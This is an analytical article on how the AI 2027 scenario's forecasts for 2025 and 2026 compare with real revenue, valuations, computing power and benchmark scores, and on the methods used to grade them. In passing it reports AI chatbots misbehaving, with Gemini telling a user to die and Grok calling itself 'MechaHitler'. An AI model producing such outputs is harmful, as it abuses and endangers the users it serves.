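For algorithms, the auditor multiplied together the savings from published techniques. Cautious figures for better training procedures, more efficient model designs and cleaner data gave 3.5x, and optimistic ones gave 10x. The auditor converted these to between 0.4 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, and concluded that Aschenbrenner's prediction of 0.5 held up. However, the auditor spread the savings over "15 months since GPT-4", when 27 months had passed. Over 27 months, the same savings come to between 0.24 and 0.44 a year, below the prediction.

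Unhobbling is harder still to measure, because it requires turning a better test score into an equivalent amount of computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, raised a model's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71% with further training, but there is no agreed rate for converting that gain into FLOP. The auditor guessed 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, which is so wide that hardly any outcome would have fallen outside it.

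The audit also covered industrial figures, which are easier to observe:

| Quantity | Level needed in mid-2025 to stay on Aschenbrenner's trend | What the auditor found |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| World investment in AI | $300 billion | About $320 billion from four companies, though not all of it for AI |
| Share of TSMC's advanced wafers | Around 15% | 6% to 7% |
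| Share of US electricity | 3% | 2.3% to 2.9%, including power that companies had contracted for but weren't yet using |

The auditor judged that chip supply had met all its checkpoints, although the wafer share was less than half of what the trend required. Overall, the auditor concluded that the data "roughly supported" Aschenbrenner's pace. The individual rows are more useful than that verdict because they show that total spending was on schedule while the largest single cluster was well behind.

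An audit of this kind tests the inputs to a forecast. Aschenbrenner's most important claim is that a given amount of effective computation will produce an AI that can do research, and measuring the computation can't show whether that is true. The auditor said so in the conclusion.

### The pace of progress

The AI Futures Project wanted one number for how far reality was ahead of or behind AI 2027, and graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026 by pace. For each quantity, the calculation is:

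pace = time the story takes to reach the observed value ÷ time reality took to reach it

Both times run from publication on 3 April 2025. Unlike a simple percentage error, this measure puts dollars, FLOP and test scores on one scale. A 20% shortfall is five weeks of growth for a quantity that grows tenfold a year, but more than two years of growth for one that grows 10% a year.

Company valuation is a simple case. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the team published. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October 2025. Lifland later put the grade for valuation at 44%, in a reply to the newsletter Second Thoughts (2026). The formula reproduces this figure if the story's date is 22 June and the real date is 1 October:

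80 days ÷ 181 days = 0.44

Choosing other days in the same two months gives paces from 0.28 (1 June and 31 October) to 0.49 (30 June and 1 October). The story is precise only to the month, so the second digit of a pace over such a short period is meaningless.

Revenue can also be used to check the formula. Lifland said the team's 80% grade for money was the average of the valuation and revenue grades, so revenue must have scored about 1.16x. In the story, annualized revenue is $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion a year later. At a steady growth rate, it would pass $20 billion in early February 2026, 306 days after publication. OpenAI had about $20 billion by the end of 2025, after 272 days. The formula gives 306 ÷ 272 = 1.13x, which is close enough, since the $20 billion is a rounded figure.

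A pace also depends on the starting value the grader uses. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. The team counted from 72%, so AI had gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. If the story's score rises in a straight line, that is a pace of about 0.19x at the deadline. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* counts from 65%, the best score its author found for March 2025, so AI had gained 9.5 of the predicted 20 points, a pace of about 0.48x.

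The lowest grade in the set, 17% for how much AI speeds up AI research, is largely due to the team's estimate of the speedup in early 2025, which it decided after publishing was too high. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the beginning of the story, so the formula counted almost no progress along the story's timeline. Kokotajlo, also replying to Second Thoughts, said that the speedup had grown at about the expected rate from a lower base. Second Thoughts had taken the 17% to mean that the speedup was 17% of the predicted size. Lifland corrected this to a pace "17% slower" than predicted, but that would be 0.83x, which doesn't fit his own explanation of why the number is so low.

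Some readers directly estimate how far reality lags behind the story. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from around the start of October 2025, put progress about one month behind. Six months had passed since the story's publication, so five months' progress had taken six months, or about 0.83x the story's pace.

### Turning a pace into a date

If reality keeps moving at a constant fraction of the story's speed, any date in the story can be converted:

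new date = 3 April 2025 + (story's date − 3 April 2025) ÷ pace

AI 2027 describes a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. The year begins 638 days after publication and ends 1,002 days after it. At 0.65x the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start after 638 ÷ 0.65 = 982 days, in December 2027, and end after 1,002 ÷ 0.65 = 1,542 days, in June 2029. It would therefore start 11 months late and last about 18 months instead of 12.

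The project published the same result as "late-2027 to mid-2029" but didn't adopt it as a forecast. It expected growth in training computation and in the human research workforce to slow, so the pace measured in 2025 would be too fast for later years. It therefore set up its forecasting model to produce the 0.65x dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

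Over a span this long, small differences in pace shift the predicted date by months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both results fit the formula if the Automated Coder arrives around January 2027 in the story. The predicted date also depends on the milestone. AI 2027 dates the more demanding Superhuman Coder to March 2027, which becomes November 2027 at 75% speed.

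### How to average the grades

The figure of 65% summarizes 15 separate predictions, and the project's own alternatives range from 58% to 84%. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, gives 58% to 66%, depending on whether the grader uses means or medians. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice moves the takeoff by almost a year:

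| Method of averaging | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 0.58x | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| By category, highest result | 0.66x | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 0.75x | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 0.84x | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The gap exists because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose, for example, that a grader has six computing predictions at 1x, three benchmark predictions at 0.6x and one prediction about research speedup at 0.2x. The mean of the ten is 0.8x and the median is 1x. The mean of the three categories is 0.6x, because the single speedup prediction has as much weight as all six computing predictions.

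The project preferred the category average. It argued that most disagreement is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing, and that graders can observe capabilities directly, so computing shouldn't dominate the grade. This is a fair reason to give computing less weight, but doing so increases the influence of the research speedup, which Lifland described to Second Thoughts as "more of an educated guess" than the other metrics because nobody can observe it directly.

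Even the type of mean affects the answer. The valuation and revenue grades, 0.44x and 1.16x, have an ordinary average of 0.80x. But the conversion to a date divides by the pace, so it is just as reasonable to average the delays. At 0.44x everything takes 2.27 times as long as in the story, and at 1.16x it takes 0.86 times as long. These average 1.57 times as long, a pace of 0.64x. A grader who averages speeds will get an earlier date than one who averages delays, unless all the speeds are equal.

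A grader also has to decide which predictions to include in the average. When the project regraded the scenario in August 2026, its range of 70% to 90% came from both the choice of metrics and the way of averaging them. It had dropped older predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing. The scenario's worst miss was its prediction of public attention to AI. In the comments, Kokotajlo passed on the argument that public attention doesn't speed up or slow down AI progress. He thought the team perhaps should have left this prediction out, which would have made the pace faster. Another commenter defended counting it as a miss, but agreed that it should have a separate grade. Public attention is relevant to whether AI 2027 described the world correctly, but it is a poor guide to when the Automated Coder will arrive.

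### Does one multiplier fit everything?

Converting a pace into a date assumes that reality resembles a film of the story playing at reduced speed, with every quantity slowed by the same amount. The grades can test this assumption. Each one implies a date in the story that reality had reached by the end of 2025:

| Quantity | Pace | Matching date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | 1.13x | Early February 2026 |
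| Valuation | 0.44x | June 2025 |
| Speedup of AI research | 0.17x | Mid-May 2025 |

The quantities were up to nine months apart, so no single moment in the story matched the real world. A time-horizon prediction could be graded at 1.04x or 0.66x, the two ends of the range, depending on which of two published curves the grader uses.

Individual grades can also change quickly. By Lifland's account, the valuation grade rose from 0.44x to roughly on schedule within a few months of the February 2026 grading, because investors were by then valuing the leading companies at close to the story's $1 trillion. Valuations jump when a company raises money, so the pace measured just before a funding round can be half the pace measured just after it. Valuation grades are the most prone to sudden changes, since benchmarks and computing capacity rise in smaller steps.

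The average is still useful if the errors come mostly from noise and poor starting estimates, because the quantities should then converge over time, and a long average is the best guide to all of them. But if the differences are real, the date depends on the quantities that drive the story's events. Second Thoughts called the research speedup the most important part of the forecast, since the takeoff consists of AI speeding up its own development. Strong revenue can pay for more chips, but it can't replace that speedup.

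The assumption is weakest for the takeoff. The grades for 2025 cover a period when people did nearly all the research, while the story's takeoff depends on AI doing it. Dividing by 0.65 lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to 18, but the benchmark scores and valuations of 2025 contain little information about how long it would last. The team estimated its length by other means, and in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median was about one year and Lifland's was about two.

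### Probability scores

Forecasters usually grade themselves with a Brier score. A forecaster gives a probability to a yes-or-no question, and the score is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On average, forecasters get their best Brier score by reporting the probability they believe, which isn't true of a simple count of hits.

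A story has no probabilities to put into this formula. Treating every sentence as a claim of 100% certainty gives an absurd result. Of the claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay that have a clear verdict, 19 were right and 7 were wrong, so his Brier score would be 7 ÷ 26 = 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% to every question. He never claimed that certainty, and told Collier that anyone who writes a full story is sure to get many things wrong.

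Other people can supply the missing probabilities. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* is a prediction market, where traders' bets set the odds. At one point traders gave a 70% chance to the story's $45 billion in revenue for 2026 and a 9% chance to China nationalizing AI research. Once these questions resolve, anyone can calculate Brier scores, but the scores will measure the traders' judgment, not the AI 2027 team's.

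A forecaster can also write down probabilities from the start. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten such forecasts partway through the year. One is an 80% forecast about whether AI can play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, so the author could grade that forecast early.

A survey is a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median answers of a group of forecasters with the results at the end of 2025:

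| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |

The AI Futures Project reported that forecasters in the same survey had expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and that the actual score was 81%. A good median should be too high about as often as it is too low. A few benchmarks aren't enough to test this, especially when the same new models raise several scores at once.

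The AI 2027 team has published probabilities separately from the story. For example, in December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027. That forecast will score 0.01 if coding hasn't been fully automated by then and 0.81 if it has. But each milestone happens only once, so this forecast's score will depend heavily on luck. Since August 2026 the team has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, nobody will know what would have happened otherwise, so the forecasts can't be scored.

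The 0.65x can also be compared with the published probabilities. Alexander had called AI 2027 an "80th percentile fast" scenario, so a pace below 1x was the likely result from the beginning. In April 2025, Lifland's median date for the Superhuman Coder was 2030, while the story has it arriving in March 2027. Arrival in mid-2030 would mean an average pace of about 0.37x. By that measure, 0.65x was slower than the story but faster than one of its main writers expected.

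## How did AI 2027's numbers for 2025 and 2026 turn out?

The AI Futures Project has graded AI 2027 twice. On 12 February 2026 it found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the story's pace, and on 16 August it put the figure at 70% to 90%. Individual quantities varied far more than these averages suggest. Company revenue ran ahead of the story, computing power roughly kept up, and benchmark scores lagged. The clearest misses of 2026 were about China and public opinion.

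### The measurements for 2025

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) | Behind, at 0.44x |
| Computing power in general | Seven separate predictions | Close to most of them | Mostly on pace |
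| Largest training run, late 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 | Possibly behind |
| Speedup of AI research | Rising from an early-2025 estimate that the team later lowered | Lower than predicted | Behind, at 0.17x |
| Coding time horizon | Two different curves | Between the two | 0.66x or 1.04x |

The coding benchmark forecast is the easiest miss to check. The best model of mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, solved 74.5% of the problems, and the AI Futures Project called the progress "surprisingly slow". By the end of December the record was 80.9%, still below AI 2027's forecast for mid-2025.

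AI 2027's prediction that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified was demanding. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark, and together they had solved only 87% of the problems. Other analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. A single model would have had to solve nearly as many problems as all of Epoch's models combined, half a year before Epoch did its count.

The revenue prediction was more impressive. OpenAI had about $7 billion in annualized revenue when AI 2027 came out, so reaching the predicted $18 billion by December required 2.6-fold growth in nine months. OpenAI grew slightly faster than that.

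The valuations in AI 2027 stay near or above 43 times annualized revenue, the ratio at which investors valued OpenAI in April 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's $500 billion valuation was only 25 times its revenue, so the forecast got a low grade for valuation although sales were on schedule.

On computing power, the graders made an exception for the size of the largest training run. In the story, OpenBrain has trained Agent-0 with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025, and a model four times as large is in training. Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess was that no leading company had gone substantially beyond GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five weeks before AI 2027 came out. They said they were extremely uncertain, because companies disclose so little about their training runs.

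One of AI 2027's correct predictions may have the same cause as this miss. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that "finishes training" would become "a bit of a misnomer", since companies would keep updating their models. The graders agreed, citing GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Outsiders generally guess that all three are built on one base model, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. If they're right, OpenAI got through 2025 by adding training to a model it already had, whereas AI 2027 predicted constant updates to a much bigger base model.

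### The events of 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland also went through the mid-2025 and late 2025 chapters almost sentence by sentence and judged most of the text to be on schedule.

In AI 2027, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and the graders wrote that such agents did struggle to find users. In the scenario, more specialized coding agents also start to change programming without much public attention. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, was already bringing in more than $500 million a year and that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

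Some details were off, such as programmers giving their agents instructions through Slack or Teams, which they mostly didn't do. The story also describes agents as "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, with people sharing their funniest failures on social media. The graders found this broadly accurate, though they thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than they had expected.

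AI 2027's main error was putting OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the graders estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The size of the gap affects the later plot, because a company two months ahead can't slow down for long without losing its lead. One reader commented that naming a leader no longer made sense, since the companies were ahead in different areas, and asked how the team could grade the prediction without saying which company it had in mind.

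AI 2027 had led the same reader to expect companies to use their best models privately for months, but the reader thought the delay in early 2026 was more like one month. The delay was six weeks for one important model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic started using internally on 24 February 2026 and announced on 7 April.

AI 2027 describes Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of late 2025, as "great at helping with AI research", good at hacking, and able to help terrorists design biological weapons. Real AI systems helped a lot with coding but much less with the rest of research. They were strong at hacking when working with a person, but the graders weren't sure how good they were alone. The graders judged the biological prediction on track because OpenAI had raised its internal rating of that risk to "High" and Anthropic had moved its models to a stricter level of protection.

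AI 2027 also says that by late 2025 there are no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote limits the prediction to behavior that users didn't prompt, and the graders left the case open because users had prompted only some of what Grok wrote.

These verdicts are more subjective than the numerical grades. The forecasters judged their own predictions, and a phrase like "beginning to transform their professions" fits many outcomes. Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. AI 2027 describes a written specification for how OpenBrain's model should behave, and the graders noted that AI companies already had such documents when the scenario came out.

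### Forecasters who wrote no story

AI 2027's numbers can be compared with a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication about AI, in which people forecast 2025 one number at a time. The survey collected answers from 421 people around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed them a year later with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were readers of the AI Digest's newsletter and people who saw the survey on X. Nearly three quarters reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their outlook was close to AI 2027's, so the comparison mostly tests the forecasting method.

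| Benchmark | AI 2027 | Survey median for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% (mid-2025) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 80% (early 2026) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 85% (early 2026) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.3 (early 2026) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The story's figures were all too high for the end of 2025, although three of them had a few more months to come true. The survey's forecasts were too low on computer use and far too low on hacking. On Cybench, the story's straight-line extrapolation was much closer than the median forecast, even allowing for the story's later date. Few respondents explained their hacking forecasts, but those who did tended to think that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, or didn't extend the existing trend. The RE-Bench result comes from a Google model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks,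 and Epoch thought other models might have done better.

The difference in revenue was larger. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. AI 2027 projected $18 billion for its leading company alone.

Part of the survey's error came from an out-of-date starting point. The organizers told respondents that the three companies had $4.7 billion, a total that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied by two or three, but even three times the correct figure would have been $19.2 billion, which was too low because real revenue grew about 4.8-fold. A few months later, Dean used much the same method but did better because he started from a newer number and assumed faster growth.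 He projected that OpenAI's yearly sales would grow 3.5-fold, from $4 billion to $14 billion.

Survey respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. AI 2027 had described an AI with that level of risk as already existing in late 2025.

AI 2027 and the survey's respondents both overestimated how fast SWE-bench Verified scores would rise and how much the public would worry about AI. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. The respondents made these errors without writing a story, so AI 2027's format probably didn't cause them. Economists complain that people who work on a technology overestimate its importance,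 and Epoch's author saw the error about public worry as an example.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected it later. One-year accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which group is right about 2030. For the same reason, AI 2027's good results on revenue and hacking are weak evidence for its later predictions.

### An outsider's count

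*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, sums up the first year of the AI 2027 Tracker, whose author works on AI transformation and has no connection to the AI 2027 team. It counts 27 of 53 predictions as successes so far, of which 14 are confirmed, 3 are ahead of schedule and 10 are on track.

Unlike the authors' gradings by pace, the tracker gives each prediction its own page with the original claim, the evidence for and against, and what would change the verdict. It counts political and security predictions as much as benchmark scores, and its verdicts don't record how many months early or late an event was. AI agents collect new evidence every week, and the tracker's author approves each change of status by hand.

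The tracker isn't fully independent of the AI Futures Project, because its author checks verdicts against outside references where possible, and one of these is the project's own grading. The agreement between 51% of predictions on schedule and a pace of 65% also means little, since one figure counts predictions and the other measures speed. If every event in a scenario arrived at 65% of the predicted speed, all of them would be late by a strict count.

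The post's main argument is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. In AI 2027, Agent-2 becomes a dangerous hacker in early 2027. Anthropic reported about a year earlier, in April 2026, that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself, an ability that was a side effect of training it to code and reason. The tracker's author also judged that dealings between the US Department of Defense and AI companies were ahead of schedule, while benchmark scores and increases in computing power were mostly behind.

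But hacking is also a capability. If Mythos Preview could do in April 2026 what Agent-2 does in early 2027, one of the story's most important capability predictions came true early, and the pattern depends partly on how that prediction is categorized. The post also differs from the February grading, in which computing power was mostly on pace. Although the post's author conceded that most capability predictions were running behind, only 4 of the 53 are labeled "behind". Another 13 are labeled "emerging", which could include predictions that are already late as well as those beginning to come true.

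### The August regrading

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note to its February post saying that a preliminary analysis of newer data pointed to about 75%. It published the full regrading in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The team had changed its list of predictions as well as its data. It dropped the older benchmark and computing predictions, and it left out the computing budget of DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, because it had too little information about the real equivalent. It also now estimated the speedup of AI research separately for public models and for the models that companies use internally.

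Dropping the old benchmark scores raised the average by removing the SWE-bench miss. Dropping the old computing predictions removed several that had been close to schedule, which lowered any average that counts each prediction equally. The new list makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, because a score from mid-2025 contains little information about 2026. But the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% reflects both real acceleration and a different choice of predictions, and the August figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole forecast.

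Revenue had moved furthest ahead of the story, in which the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*). The grade for the speedup of AI research was still far below the others, and the AI Futures Project again attributed part of the gap to its old estimate of the starting point. But in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a new METR estimate to put AI's acceleration of Anthropic's overall progress five months ahead of the story.

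The team called its early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very on-point. In it, OpenBrain uses its own coding agents to do research faster than its rivals, and protects its secrets well enough to stop cybercrime gangs and disgruntled employees. The graders doubted that any company's security was that good. They weren't sure how to count AI agents as attackers, but wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against current ones. They thought the companies might do better if the question was only whether someone could steal a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model.

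The graders judged the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", to be more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes getting chips for them. The graders said they aren't China experts, but thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. They expected that China had woken up to AI to some extent, as had happened elsewhere.

The chapter was wrong about how the Chinese government would react to trailing the US in AI, but two of its figures held up better. In the story, the best Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The team estimated the real gap at about seven months, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The team also still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, but admitted that it didn't have a great sense of the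 true number.

The forecast for public attention had the largest error. The survey that the team had chosen as its measure showed no progress, although the graders felt that people were paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A commenter replied that their impression was unreliable because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. Kokotajlo agreed that, without other information, readers should trust the survey over the team's impressions, but suggested also checking other measures, such as how many members of Congress talk about catastrophic risks from AI.

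### Revenue and valuation near the end of 2026

The story's figures for the end of 2026 fall due on 31 December, but most of the evidence is already in. By November, two real companies were close enough to OpenBrain to compare:

| | AI 2027, end of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | $55 billion | $81 billion | About $50 billion |
| Revenue for the calendar year | $45 billion | Roughly $53 billion (estimate) | Roughly $35 billion (estimate) |
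| Valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Valuation divided by annualized revenue | 45 | 22 | 25 |

Anthropic had about $9 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, half of what the story gives its leading company, OpenBrain. By May 2026 it had $47 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a November filing put the figure at $81 billion and that the company had warned of much slower growth ahead. If the $81 billion is October's rate, Anthropic reached it about six months before OpenBrain would. In the story, OpenBrain's revenue grows from $55 billion at the end of 2026 to $100 billion in mid-2027, passing $81 billion in late April. The pace formula gives 754 ÷ 576 days, or about 1.3x.

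OpenAI, the company on which Dean had modeled OpenBrain's revenue, ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenBrain's revenue passes $50 billion on almost exactly the same date if it grows steadily through 2026. OpenAI had reached that level two months earlier and then stopped growing, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections. AI 2027, published in April 2025, came closer to OpenAI's November 2026 revenue than the company's internal planning did.

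*Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported from a filing that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Steady growth in annualized revenue from $9 billion in December to $47 billion in May would give about $16 billion for the first half. A fourth quarter at the $81 billion annualized rate would add about $20 billion, for a calendar-year total of about $53 billion. Anthropic looks likely to reach the story's $45 billion even if this estimate is some way off, because if the fourth quarter only matched the third, it would need just $11 billion from the first half.

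OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported. That implies a little under $7 billion for the second quarter and between $5 billion and $7 billion for the first. If OpenAI takes in $12.5 billion in the last quarter, its current rate, it would finish the year at about $35 billion. That is well short of $45 billion, although the current rate is within 10% of the story's annualized figure. Judged by OpenAI's revenue, the forecast is therefore either nearly right or clearly too high, depending on which of the team's two numbers is the target.

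The measured pace also depends on whether the grader follows one company or whichever is leading. OpenBrain is always the leader, so the natural comparison was OpenAI at the end of 2025 and Anthropic a year later. Taking the highest figure each time can only raise the measured pace. The pace is about 1.1x for OpenAI alone and 1.3x for Anthropic up to the end of September.

Growth has slowed at both companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold between December and May but only 1.7-fold between May and the November filing. In August the AI Futures Project assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, down from tenfold in the past few years. From the end of July to the end of October, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of about 2.4-fold a year. Even so, its annualized revenue needs to grow only another 23% to reach the story's $100 billion by mid-2027.

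Valuation is behind AI 2027's scenario, but much less so than in February. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, close to the $1 trillion that AI 2027 gives its leading company, OpenBrain, for April. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share, which made it worth about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, for a valuation of $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If OpenBrain's valuation grows steadily from $1 trillion in mid-April to $2.5 trillion at the end of December, the pace relative to the scenario is 0.97x at the opening price, 0.90x at the closing price and 0.83x at the offer price.

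Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, gave a lower market value for Anthropic, "over $1.3 trillion", at a share price of around $97. That implies about 13 billion shares, while the other figures all imply about 18 billion, so Tangermann's market value probably leaves some shares out. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off going public until 2027.

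The target for OpenBrain's valuation is uncertain too. The February grading gave it as $2.5 trillion for the end of 2026, but when a reader of Second Thoughts asked about it a few months later, Lifland checked the scenario again and found $3 trillion for December. The reader expected the leading company to be worth about $2 trillion by then, which Lifland called a reasonable prediction. Either figure from the scenario would make OpenBrain one of the most valuable companies in the world. Anthropic is in that group at $1.75 trillion, but on the day Anthropic listed, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, and Microsoft and Nvidia were each worth more than $3.5 trillion.

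AI 2027 underestimated how fast the leading company's revenue would grow and overestimated what investors would pay for each dollar of it, and the second error was larger. In November, investors valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized revenue. At the 43 times they paid for OpenAI in April 2025, Anthropic would have been worth about $3.5 trillion, far above the scenario's figure.

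## Why was the coding time-horizon curve disputed?

The AI Futures Project gave AI 2027 two grades for coding time horizons in 2025, 0.66x and 1.04x, because the scenario had two curves. The team drew one from a simple formula and put it on the website. The other came from the simulation the team used to argue that a Superhuman Coder could arrive by 2027. Critics began finding faults in the simulation within weeks of publication, and later in the website curve.

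### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used 170 software and research tasks from three collections. METR set each task's length by averaging the times of the people who finished it. For each AI, METR then fitted a logistic curve to the results, with the predicted chance of success falling from near 100% on the shortest tasks toward 0% on the longest. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

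Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its odds of success therefore fell from four to one on 15-minute tasks to even on 56-minute tasks, roughly halving each time task length doubled.

METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From 2024 onward the doubling time was about half as long, but METR had few data points for that period.

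### From a horizon to a date

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, extended this trend in the timelines supplement. They set a high bar. The company must be able to spend 5% of its computing on running 30 times as many AI coders as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The simpler of their two methods has six steps:

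1. Start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a Superhuman Coder would need on METR's kind of task. Lifland chose 10 years of working time, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
3. Choose the current doubling time. Both chose 4.5 months, between the long-run trend and the recent one.
4. Decide whether later doublings take as long as the first.
5. Add about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models internally than the public does.
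6. Speed up the whole process as AI begins to help with AI research.

The fourth step has a large effect on the date. If the horizon grows exponentially, every doubling takes the same time, and *n* doublings take 4.5 × *n* months. In the faster-than-exponential case, Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, so the total is:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1

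The table applies both formulas from 1 April 2025, leaving out the last two steps.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | December 2028 | September 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | May 2031 | April 2028 |

With Lifland's requirement, the choice of formula moves the date by three years. He gave each of the two formulas a 45% chance and growth slower than exponential a 10% chance. The AI Futures Project ran the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from a range around each estimate. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a Superhuman Coder was August 2027. His overall median was 2030 because he expected obstacles that were not in the simulation.

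### The objection to the curve's shape

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at its faster-than-exponential formula. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon the Superhuman Coder needs. A Reddit user ran the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still 2026.

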